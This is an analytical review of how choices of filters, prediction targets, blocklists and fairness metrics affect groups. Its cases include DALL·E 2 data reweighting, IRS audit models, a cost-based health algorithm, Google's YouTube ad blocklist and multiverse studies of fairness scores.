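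This result comes from one small type of model and one source of toxic text, which is too little to support Li and colleagues' description of it as a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic text. It is even weaker evidence about how filtering affects different demographic groups. The Toxigen prompts concern 13 groups, but the published scores average over them. The 4chan posts came from a board known for political abuse, so they added hostility towards minorities and did not restore pages by minorities that the C4 list had removed.

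Correcting a model later can also bring back the problem that Xu and colleagues found. PPLM, like steering, changes a model's internal activations, and it increased perplexity more on tweets that mentioned minorities. *UniDetox* (2025) distilled a detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL and used it to detoxify three larger models without adjusting the method for each. If such a text also taught models to avoid a dialect, the fault could spread to every model tuned on it. A developer would want to test the corrected model on several dialects before choosing to keep toxic text in the training data and correct the model later.

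### Women in DALL·E 2's pictures

The best-documented repair comes from DALL·E 2, a model OpenAI released in 2022 that generates images from written descriptions and was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company first used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, setting them to catch nearly all such images even if they also removed harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

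To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on unfiltered data and another on filtered data, with the same settings. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI did not publish counts of the pictures, but it did count words in the training captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

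OpenAI suggests two likely causes, either of which would remove more pictures of women. The original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been more likely to label a picture as sexual if it showed a woman.

The caption figures alone seem too small to explain the change in the pictures. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. Perhaps the filter removed a larger share of women from business scenes, or the model exaggerated a small imbalance in its data. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

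OpenAI explains its repair with an example of cats and dogs. Suppose a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures from a dataset that had equal numbers of each. Cats now make up two thirds of the remaining pictures. Doubling the loss on each dog picture gives cats and dogs equal weight in training again.

For real data, nobody has to list the affected categories. OpenAI trained a second classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections, to estimate which collection an image $x$ came from. It then gave each remaining image the weight

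$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}$$

The equality holds because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from each collection. The right-hand side is how common such an image was before filtering, divided by how common it is afterwards. A dog picture has a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, so its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A cat picture's weight is 0.75, so dogs get twice the weight of cats, as required.

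The classifier must not be too accurate. All the remaining images have passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but not predict the filter's individual decisions.

With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions were each within about 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the model's pictures were much closer to the unfiltered model's on the examples that had shown the problem. Because the aim was to match the unfiltered model, the repaired model should still produce more male than female chief executives, and removing the bias in the original images would need a different method.

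The same method could in principle offset the removal rates in C4 by giving each remaining page of African American English about 1.6 times the weight of a White-aligned page. But extra weight cannot recover a kind of writing that the filter has removed completely, and the pages that pass a word list may differ from those it removes.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. It does not measure how much this helped. By default, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were disproportionately female, white and young, but the system card does not test whether the new filters caused this.

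### From a gap in the text to a gap in the model

Experiments of this kind are scarce. Stranisci and Hardmeier wrote in 2025 that research on how filters affect vulnerable groups was lacking, and Stranisci and colleagues said much the same in 2026. Longpre's and Li's teams together trained about 40 language models, but their main results are averages over groups. The claim that filtering a language model's training text harms some groups more than others therefore still rests largely on the 2021 experiment by Welbl and colleagues.

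A gap in the training text suggests a gap in the model but does not prove one. A model may learn a dialect's vocabulary from the pages that remain, and much of its grammar from other kinds of English. The removed pages may contain more insults about a group than information about it. Developers may also change the model's behaviour after training. For example, OpenAI added a technique to DALL·E 2 that varied the people in pictures when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

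The size of a gap in the text is also a poor guide to its effect on the model. In the GLIDE test, a modest change in caption frequencies accompanied a drastic change in the pictures of chief executives. In C4, a large gap might make little difference. African American English would have been very rare there even without the word list, so a model might do badly on the dialect either way.

A direct test would compare models trained on three versions of C4: one filtered with the word list, one without that filter, and one with the same amount of text removed at random. Testing the models on the tweets that Xu and colleagues used would show whether the list widened the gap between dialects. Each of the billion-weight models that Li and colleagues trained took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. At that rate, five runs of each version would take under 2,900 processor-hours, which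 a university group could easily manage.

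## Case studies of systems in use

The experiments described so far measured losses, toxicity scores and error rates on test data, and did not affect anyone's loans or taxes. Case studies of systems in use come closer to showing such effects. They are a poor guide to how often design choices cause harm, because researchers and journalists tend to study systems they already suspect. They also depend on access that few operators give. The most detailed case here was possible because the US Treasury let academics work with confidential tax records.

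### Whether people underpaid, or by how much

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, can audit only a small share of taxpayers and has used models since the 1970s to help select them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested how the choice of what to predict changes which taxpayers the models select. The study used about 71,900 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had selected at random and checked line by line. Ordinary audits would have been less useful because they reveal underpayments only among people whom the IRS had a reason to select.

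Some of the models predicted whether a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200, and others predicted how much the taxpayer had underpaid. For each model, the researchers simulated auditing the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, or about 1.1 million people. That percentage matched the IRS's average audit rate in those years. The two kinds of model can rank the same taxpayers differently, as the following example of two hypothetical taxpayers shows.

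| | Taxpayer A, low income | Taxpayer B, high income |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having underpaid | 95% | 60% |
| Amount, if underpaid | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected amount | $475 | $12,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $20 | $800 |
| Expected amount per dollar of cost | $23.75 | $15 |

A model that predicts whether people underpaid ranks A first, while one that predicts the expected amount ranks B first. The loss function also matters, as it did for the care budgets. For someone with a 40% chance of owing $20,000 and a 60% chance of owing nothing, the best prediction is $8,000 under squared loss and zero under absolute loss.

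The next table gives the paper's yearly estimates for the whole country. The linear model resembles the kind the IRS has traditionally used. A random forest averages many decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns.

| What the model predicts | Tax found | Audits that found no significant underpayment | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people underpaid (linear model) | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
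| Whether people underpaid (random forest) | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| How much they underpaid (random forest) | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge of the amount | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The random forest was much better than the linear model at picking people who had underpaid, but it found only half as much unpaid tax. It concentrated on lower-middle and middle incomes and selected nobody from the top fifth, who reported more than about $86,000. When the researchers trained the model to predict how much people had underpaid instead of whether they had, audits moved towards high earners and the tax found more than tripled. Black and colleagues suggest that high earners' returns are harder to predict, so a yes-or-no model favours small underpayments that can be predicted with more confidence.

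Predicting the amount also leads to more audits of people who did nothing wrong. With 1.1 million audits, about 262,000 people a year would be audited without anything significant being found, compared with 39,000 under the yes-or-no random forest. Somebody who thinks needless audits are worse than uncollected tax could reasonably prefer the model that finds less money.

Even the choice of a $200 cut-off affected the results. With a cut-off of $5,000, the random forest selected low earners even more heavily, but at $10,000 it selected almost entirely high earners, and the audits found $10.1 billion. The share of unsuccessful audits rose to 64%, probably in part because an audit that found $9,000 now counted as a failure.

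The researchers also added fairness constraints to the yes-or-no random forest. Requiring equalized odds between income groups cut the tax found to $0.53 billion. The groups' rates matched to within two percentage points over all predictions on the training data, but not among the tiny fraction of people who would face an audit. A simpler rule, that audit rates must never fall as income rises, reduced the tax found by only $50 million. Changing the target gained the team far more than either constraint did.

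These comparisons hold the number of audits fixed, which favours expensive audits. Black and colleagues estimate that the IRS spent about $125 million a year on examiners' time, a quarter of what the amount-based plan would need. With that budget, ranking people by predicted amount found $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion from ranking them by probability. Ranking them by predicted amount per dollar of audit cost would find $21.1 billion, but almost all the audits would fall on low earners, and Taxpayer A would again rank first.

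That last figure is probably too high, because it combines the cost of ordinary audits, many of them done by post, with underpayments that examiners found by checking returns line by line. Audits of low earners are also cheap partly because the IRS sends a letter and treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite research finding that up to 75% of postal audits of people claiming one tax credit went against the taxpayer because the letter couldn't be delivered or the reply was missing or inadequate.

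The researchers didn't have the IRS's models, so they can't say how much its choice of target affected real audits. Their version of the older linear model selected high earners more often than low earners. But in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than any other income group except people earning nearly $1 million. Much of that difference probably came from programmes aimed at particular tax credits.

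### Which underpayments count

Many of these audits involve the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the income of low-paid workers. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. Tax returns do not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against records in which some taxpayers had stated their race. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* attributes 14% of the gap to Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the EITC and 78% to Black claimants being audited more often than other claimants.

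The IRS's main program for selecting EITC claimants to audit is designed to find people who claimed too much in credits. Elzayn and colleagues compared this objective with total underpayment, which also includes tax on hidden income. The table shows the audit rates that would result if the IRS kept auditing 1.45% of claimants.

| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Black claimants | Other claimants |
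|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The two objectives select different kinds of mistakes. The largest total underpayments come from business owners, disproportionately not Black, who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. An estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns contained an error about a dependant, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues think family structure may explain part of this difference, because an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child even when supporting that child.

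Prediction errors add to the disparity. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, Black claimants would face audits 1.9 times as often as others, but with predictions the ratio is 2.6. One possible cause is missing data, since birth certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father.

Changing the objective to total underpayment would reverse the disparity, with other claimants audited almost four times as often as Black claimants. That could be fair if audits should target the largest underpayments, but it would not satisfy someone who wants equal audit rates.

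It would also require a different kind of audit. An EITC audit costs the IRS an average of about $23 if the taxpayer has no substantial business income and about $370 if the taxpayer does. The share of audits in the more expensive group would rise from 3% to 93%. The extra underpayments found would exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants, at least at first.

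### How the IRS responded

According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS says that limited resources pushed it towards simple audits by post. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes how Congress and two watchdogs also pressed the agency to audit more EITC claimants after reports of improper payments. Focusing on overclaimed credits therefore served a goal set by other parts of government.

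The IRS also blamed unscrupulous tax preparers. It estimated that Black taxpayers made up 26% of EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all EITC claimants. This difference is too small to explain the whole gap. Even if the IRS audited only customers of high-risk preparers, chosen at random, Black claimants would face audits about 1.4 times as often as others, far below the observed ratio of 2.9.

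The IRS updated its scoring of EITC returns, worked on filling gaps in its data about parents and promised that, from the 2024 fiscal year, it would conduct fewer postal audits focused on refundable credits. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, confirmed that the number of these audits had fallen and that the IRS was testing two new selection models. But the IRS did not yet have results from those efforts, or goals for measuring their success.

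Part of the problem is how the IRS measures success. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, criticises the no-change rate, the share of audits that bring in no extra tax. The IRS wanted this rate to be low. But an audit counts as a change if the taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letter, and IRS officials said Black taxpayers are more likely not to answer. The IRS also uses past results to plan new audits, so it may learn to select people who don't reply instead of people who underpaid. GAO recommended excluding unanswered letters from the rate and adding other measures, such as the amount of revenue protected. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations.

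Events since then make it hard to isolate the effect of the new models. *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) reports that the agency lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years and began about 30% fewer audits of individuals. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the extra tax proposed after in-person field audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the amount from postal audits rose in 2025. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) found in September 2026 that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. Any change in the racial gap since 2023 could be due to a new model, fewer EITC audits or the loss of experienced examiners.

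Outsiders can see little of the IRS's other models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in June 2025. The IRS did not have to report 65 of them publicly because they were either too sensitive or exempt research projects. Readers can't tell from the published studies alone whether the EITC programme was unusual.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

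Predicting dollars was fairer than predicting a simpler outcome in the tax study, but it led to racial bias in a case from American health care. Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated it as a measure of need. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

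The algorithm could predict costs perfectly and still have this fault. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care in a year and the other receives $7,000 because they have more difficulty seeing a doctor. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it turns away the patient who was already getting too little care. More accurate billing records would not help. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same level of need, so predicted cost consistently understates their need.

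*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that Black patients' share of those receiving extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if patients with the same score were equally ill, whatever their race. A model trained to predict illness would not necessarily achieve this, because people who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. It should still do better than one trained on cost, as long as diagnoses depend less on access to care than spending does.

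If a health system's stated aim is to find the patients who most need help, cost is the wrong target to predict. The choice is understandable, because the system already holds the bills and may hope to save money by helping expensive patients early. Dollars worked better in the tax study because unpaid tax was close to what the IRS wanted to find. A target can be assessed by how well it matches the aim and for whom it matches badly.

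Changing a model's prediction target doesn't always have a large effect. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) summarises research, apparently by Benami and colleagues (2021), on a programme to enforce the US Clean Water Act. The choice of target shifted attention between communities only modestly. But the programme's initial scope excluded facilities in denser areas, where minorities made up a larger share of residents, and changing the target could not have brought those facilities back in.

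### Finding YouTube videos to advertise on

Exclusion lists can also determine who benefits from a system. Google lets advertisers search for YouTube videos and channels to advertise on, but it blocks some search terms. In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology companies, opened an advertising account and tested two lists of terms. One was a list of hate phrases, and the other was a list of social and racial justice terms compiled with help from four advocacy groups. The table gives some results from The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) and related accounts.

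| Terms that advertisers could use | Terms that Google blocked |
|---|---|
| "White lives matter" | "Black Lives Matter" |
| "White power" | "Black power" |
| "blood and soil" | "reparations" |
| "14 words" | "American Muslim" |
| "heilhitler" | "heil hitler" |

The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) reports that advertisers could use more than two thirds of the hate phrases it tested. Small changes, such as removing a space, got around all but three of the blocks on the rest. The reporters chose the hateful and political terms they tested, so these proportions don't show what share of all such terms Google blocked. Pairs such as "Black power" and "White power" are better evidence of a disparity, because changing one word changed whether Google blocked the phrase.

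Google responded by blocking only some of the hate terms it had missed. It also added "Black excellence" and "civil rights" to the racial justice terms it blocked, according to Business Insider. MediaJustice, one of the groups that helped with the list, says Google reviewed the racial justice terms and did not lift its ban.

Google did not explain why it had blocked "Black Lives Matter". It may have wanted to stop hostile advertisers from placing insulting ads on activists' videos, or to spare other advertisers from controversy. Defending the gaps in the hate list, a spokesperson said that no ads ran on the hateful content because YouTube has several layers of enforcement. If those layers work, they could also check ads aimed at videos about racial justice, which weakens both reasons for the block. Google could let advertisers use the terms and review their ads, a narrower restriction than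 blocking the subject.

The harm to video makers is uncertain. YouTube's *In the news* says that videos about Black Lives Matter and Black culture "can and do monetize", that is, earn money from advertising. This is compatible with The Markup's findings, because the tests covered only one way of choosing where ads appear. The block stops a company that wants to support such videos from finding them by keyword. Nobody in these accounts measured how much income the block cost the video makers.

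The results date from April 2021, and Google has since made similar tests harder. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) explains that newly blocked words return the same response as gibberish. An auditor could still infer a block from an empty result for "Black Lives Matter", because YouTube has videos about it, but could no longer tell whether an obscure phrase was blocked or simply had no videos. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to establish what the full list contains in 2026.

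### Advertisers' own exclusion lists

Advertisers also keep their own lists of words and block their ads from appearing beside stories that contain them, a practice they call brand safety. Pluralistic (2021), a blog that discussed The Markup's findings, argues that true brand safety is impossible. A more limited objection is that a list can cost some news outlets far more than others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an advertiser excludes the word "gay", which appears in 1% of a general newspaper's stories and 60% of the stories on a news site for gay readers. If the advertiser would otherwise place 99% of its ads in the newspaper and 1% on the site, the list blocks only about 1.6% of its planned ads. The advertiser will hardly notice this, but the site loses 60% of that advertiser's business. Like the C4 list, the rule rejects a whole page because of one word, even if the page is about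 a wedding or a new law.

The site's total income might fall by much less than 60%, since other advertisers could buy the empty space, though they might pay less because fewer companies would be bidding. To measure the effect on LGBTQ or Black news outlets, researchers would need both the advertisers' lists and the outlets' accounts, which companies have little reason to publish.

An advertiser could easily design a narrower rule by exempting outlets it has checked, or by excluding a word only when it appears with others that suggest violence or pornography. Exempting the site in the example would put the advertiser's ads on only 0.6% more of the places it had planned to use, so even a cautious company would take on little extra risk.

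### Chatbots that refuse to discuss race

Some developers have similarly blocked chatbots from any conversation about race. In *Let's talk about race* (2018), Schlesinger and colleagues discuss the difficulty of building chatbots that can talk about race. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (2025) cites that paper while comparing ChatGPT with ChatBlackGPT, a chatbot intended for particular cultural and social contexts.

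A complete ban on discussing race blocks questions about discrimination at work as well as slurs, so somebody who wants advice about racist treatment gets no answer. People who never need to mention race lose nothing, so the average satisfaction score will barely change if few conversations mention it. The ban appeals to developers because they can add a few words to a list in minutes, and a chatbot that never discusses race can't make a racist remark about it.

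More recent chatbots can follow narrower instructions. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions, instructed one chatbot to play an assigned race and bring it up naturally. It instructed another not to claim any racial identity and to decline politely if asked about its own, but still allowed it to talk about race. These prompts show that a complete ban is no longer the only practical option, but they don't show how well either chatbot handled the subject. A separate guardrail could still block the conversation, as the skewed flagging rates for transgender people and women suggest.

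### Google Photos and gorillas

Google Photos came out in May 2015 with a feature that labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures. A few months later the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled Black people as gorillas. Google stopped the app from using the label.

Eight years later, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that Google and Apple still feared a similar error. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google's app also failed to find baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys in the newspaper's test pictures. Apple's app had trouble with most primates too, but it returned results for "gorilla" when the word appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

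This exclusion is easier to defend than the others. All users lose the ability to search for a few animals, a small inconvenience that does not fall mainly on Black users. The error it prevents is a racist insult, and at Google's scale even a very accurate model would sometimes make it. Google says that nearly half a billion people use search in Photos every month. If each had 1,000 pictures of people, a model that made this error on one picture in a million would still make it about 500,000 times. The loss function would have to penalize this error far more than confusing a gorilla with a chimpanzee, and even that could not guarantee that it never happened.

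A narrower rule might allow the label only when the app detects no person in the picture. That would restore the label to many zoo photographs, but it depends on reliably detecting people with dark skin, and a failure to recognise them as people may have been part of the original problem. Google could reduce the risk by testing the detector separately for different skin tones and keeping the block until the error rate for the worst-performing group fell below a threshold, which Google would have to choose.

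The block hides the model's errors without correcting them. The Museum of Failure's *Google Photos* criticizes Google for silencing the problem instead of solving it, and says the fix was still in place nearly a decade later. Google has since added a search system based on its Gemini models, which lets people describe what they want in ordinary language. The 2023 test can't show how that system behaves. A new test would need to include pictures of people as well as gorillas, because a search that finds every gorilla could still return pictures of people by mistake.

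## Re-evaluation studies: one model scored under different criteria

After training a model, a team still has to choose a metric and a decision threshold, whether to score small racial groups separately or merge them, and whose records belong in the test set. If the team has trained several versions, it also has to choose a rule for picking the final one. These are design choices as much as the loss function is, and re-evaluation studies examine them by scoring the same model, or the same set of models, in several ways.

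### Why someone has to choose a metric

A team has to choose among fairness measures because a model generally can't satisfy all of them at once. In 2017 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published a proof that a model generally can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups when the groups have different base rates. Chouldechova published a related result for yes-or-no decisions the same year. A loan model is calibrated if, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. The base rate is the share of a group who would repay, which in the first loan example was 80% for group A and 50% for group B.

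The proof is short if we measure errors by average scores. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $s_1$ the average score of its members who would repay and $s_0$ the average score of those who would default. In a calibrated model the group's average score equals its base rate, so $b\,s_1+(1-b)\,s_0=b$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{s_0}{1-s_1}=\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The right-hand side is 4 for group A and 1 for group B. If people who would repay have an average score of 0.9 in both groups, those who would default must average 0.4 in group A but only 0.1 in group B. The two groups can have the same $s_0$ and $s_1$ only if their base rates are equal or the model never makes a mistake.

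In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) conclude that choosing between criteria is a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one. They also show that some criteria have odd consequences. In the loan example, 95% of approved applicants from group A would repay, compared with 87.5% from group B. A lender who had to equalise these shares could do so by refusing some of its safest applicants from group A. For some fairness measures, rejecting the people most likely to repay is the most profitable way to comply.

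Researchers often leave calibration out of fairness evaluations. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) counted 184 papers on medical AI that used performance-based measures, such as gaps in accuracy or error rates, but only nine that assessed calibration. A doctor who reads a score as the patient's actual risk might care more about calibration than about the other measures.

### A multiverse of health-coverage models

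*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) measured the effect of many choices at once with a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of plausible choices and reports all the results. The models used census survey records to predict which Americans under 65 who earn less than $30,000 a year have public health insurance. The fairness measure was the equalized odds difference between racial groups, where 0 is parity.

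| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Features left out | none; race; sex; both |
| Racial groups dropped from training | none; the smallest; the two smallest; all but the two largest; "some other race" |
| Rescaling of numbers | no; yes |
| Age | exact; ten-year bands; three or four equal-sized groups |
| Income | exact; $10,000 bands; three or four equal-sized groups |
| Coding of ordered categories | separate yes-or-no columns; a single number |
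| Type of model | logistic regression; elastic net; random forest; gradient boosting |
| Balancing of the training and test sets | none; by coverage; by race; by both |
| Cut-off for predicting "no coverage" | scores below 0.5; the lowest 10% of scores; the lowest 25% |

The options can be combined in 61,440 ways. The resulting equalized odds differences covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.19, so accuracy accounted for about 4% of the variation, and more accurate models tended to be slightly less fair. Many models with similar performance had very different fairness scores.

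However, none of the models predicted coverage well. Their accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 72.2%. A model that gave everyone the same answer would be right 70.2% of the time on the national version of this data set, and it would get a perfect fairness score of 0, like the earlier model that rejected every university applicant.

Simson and colleagues then divided the variance of the fairness scores among the choices. To find the share due to the cut-off alone, we average the scores of all the models with each cut-off and see how much the three averages vary. We can do the same for pairs of choices, such as each cut-off with each way of balancing the data. The variation that remains after subtracting the two separate effects is their interaction. Nine choices give 511 possible effects, but three of them accounted for 77% of the variance: balancing the training and test sets (37.5%), its interaction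 with the cut-off (31.3%), and the cut-off alone (8.1%). No other effect, including that of whether the model could use race, accounted for more than 0.8%.

Because of the interaction, no cut-off was fairest in general. The 10% cut-off gave the worst average fairness when the developers balanced the sets by coverage, and the best average under every other kind of balancing. The shares also depend on which options the researchers included. If the three cut-offs had been 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the cut-off would probably have seemed unimportant.

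The calculation used a second model, trained to predict a fairness score from the choices. Simson later helped to develop an alternative. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, found that such stand-in models often fit the real results poorly. Their method, DECIDE, works directly with the results. It compares runs that differ in only one choice, measures the spread of their scores, and repeats this for every combination of the other choices:

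$$\text{importance}(i)=\Lambda_{b}\Big(\Phi\big(\{f(j,b)\}_{j}\big)\Big)$$

Here $f(j,b)$ is the score with option $j$ for choice $i$ and the combination $b$ of all other choices. $\Phi$ measures spread and $\Lambda$ summarises the spreads. Suppose a choice moves the score by 0.02 in 99 combinations out of 100 and by 0.9 in the last. Its average effect is about 0.03, but its maximum effect is 0.9. The maximum is more useful to a developer who wants to avoid rare disasters.

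### One model, 28 evaluations

In a second study, Simson and colleagues left all 61,440 models unchanged and changed only how they evaluated them. They either scored each racial group separately and took the largest gap, or compared White people with everyone else. They either kept or removed the racial groups that the developers had dropped from training. They used either the full test set or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles, residents of San Francisco, or US citizens. These options combine into 28 evaluations.

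For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores across evaluations were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.8% they were 0 and 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation but could score a perfect 0 in another.

Merging groups can shrink the measured gap without changing how the model treats anyone. Suppose a model correctly identifies 50% of White people with coverage, 70% of Asian people and 30% of Black people, and that the Asian and Black groups are the same size. Scored separately, the groups differ by up to 40 percentage points. If we merge Asian and Black people into one minority group, its rate is 50%, the same as for White people, so the gap disappears.

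### How much of the variation is chance?

The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. The national data set has 1,138,289 records, so this group would have roughly 114 people, or fewer if the study used only one state. Only some of them would be in the test set, and the equalized odds difference uses separate error rates for people with and without coverage, so in a single city the true positive rate of a small group may depend on one person.

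Suppose three groups each have one covered person in the test set, and the model has a 40% chance of identifying each covered person, whatever their race. The model then has a 72% chance of identifying at least one of the three and missing at least one, which makes the largest gap 1 even though the model treats every group alike.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects all the common summaries of differences between many groups. A measured rate is the true rate plus sampling error, and the largest gap tends to pick out the luckiest and unluckiest groups. For the variance between groups, the expected exaggeration has an exact formula:

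$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

$K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s rate. In one simulation, a model had a true accuracy of 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people. By a rough calculation, the measured accuracy of the best and worst groups would typically differ by about 28 points.

The usual way to calculate a margin of error is to resample the data many times, but the 95% intervals this produced for the variance did not include the true value, zero, in any of 1,000 simulations. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of both. Their corrected intervals included the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulations, depending on the scenario.

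Another test applied a model to the Adult data set, which records the incomes of about 49,000 Americans. The oldest age group had only about 15 people in the test set. The usual intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates between races and between age groups. The corrected intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal rates.

Small groups may also explain the strangest result in the health-coverage study, that it mattered how the developers balanced the training and test sets. This choice should hardly affect a model trained on a large data set, but it helps determine which few members of the smallest groups end up in the test set. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other random seeds and got similar importance figures. But those figures measure how much the results differed between options, not which option ranked first, so balancing would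 look important with every seed even if chance decided the ranking.

The 94.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models treat people very differently from one setting to another. Noise would also weaken the measured link between fairness and accuracy, so the true correlation may be stronger than 0.19. Noise does much less to undermine the claim that developers can manipulate a fairness score. A developer can report a flattering score even if it arose by chance, and merging groups can improve the score without relying on chance. The correction by Lum and colleagues applies to the variance, not the largest gap, so it can't be applied directly to the published scores. A rerun that left out groups with fewer than, say, 100 covered people would show how much variation remains, but it would provide no information about the people left out.

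### Do fairness metrics disagree about a model?

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure how often different metrics lead to different conclusions. The models decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The data set had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L, and so on). The study can therefore test how the metrics behave, but not whether face recognition is biased.

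The Fairness Disagreement Index rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1 across the groups. For every pair of metrics, it then averages the differences in the values and ranks they give each group. A score of 0 means complete agreement. One model scored between 1.10 and 1.14 at the main thresholds and another between 0.99 and 1.05, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

However, the index seems faulty, because the published formula compares accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either. In the paper's example, accuracy falls from the first group to the last while both error rates rise, so all three metrics rank the groups identically from best to worst. The formula gives about 0.91 for those figures, but about 0.02 if accuracy is reversed first. The example's figures are also inconsistent, since a group with error rates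 of 5% and 3% cannot have an accuracy of only 90%.

The threshold results are more informative. As the threshold for declaring a match rose, the gap in false positive rates shrank towards zero and the gap in false negative rates grew. The false positive gap should shrink, because a system that hardly ever declares a match makes hardly any false matches in any group. A company that reported only false positives could therefore improve its fairness score by raising the threshold, even if the system rejected one group's genuine matches much more often than another's. Alsayed also reports a gap in false negatives of nearly 1 at high thresholds, which is hard to believe because a very strict system should reject almost all genuine matches in every group.

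### The $50,000 cut-off

According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the Adult data set to a public collection in 1996. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues found that more than 300 papers on fairness had used it. They traced the records to a census survey from 1994, when the median income was $26,000. About 76% of all people earned less than $50,000, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

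This makes the model look unusually good for the two disadvantaged groups. A standard logistic regression was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. But predicting "below $50,000" for everyone would be right for about 76%, 88% and 89% of the same groups. The model improves on that guess by roughly nine percentage points overall, but by only three or four for Black people and women.

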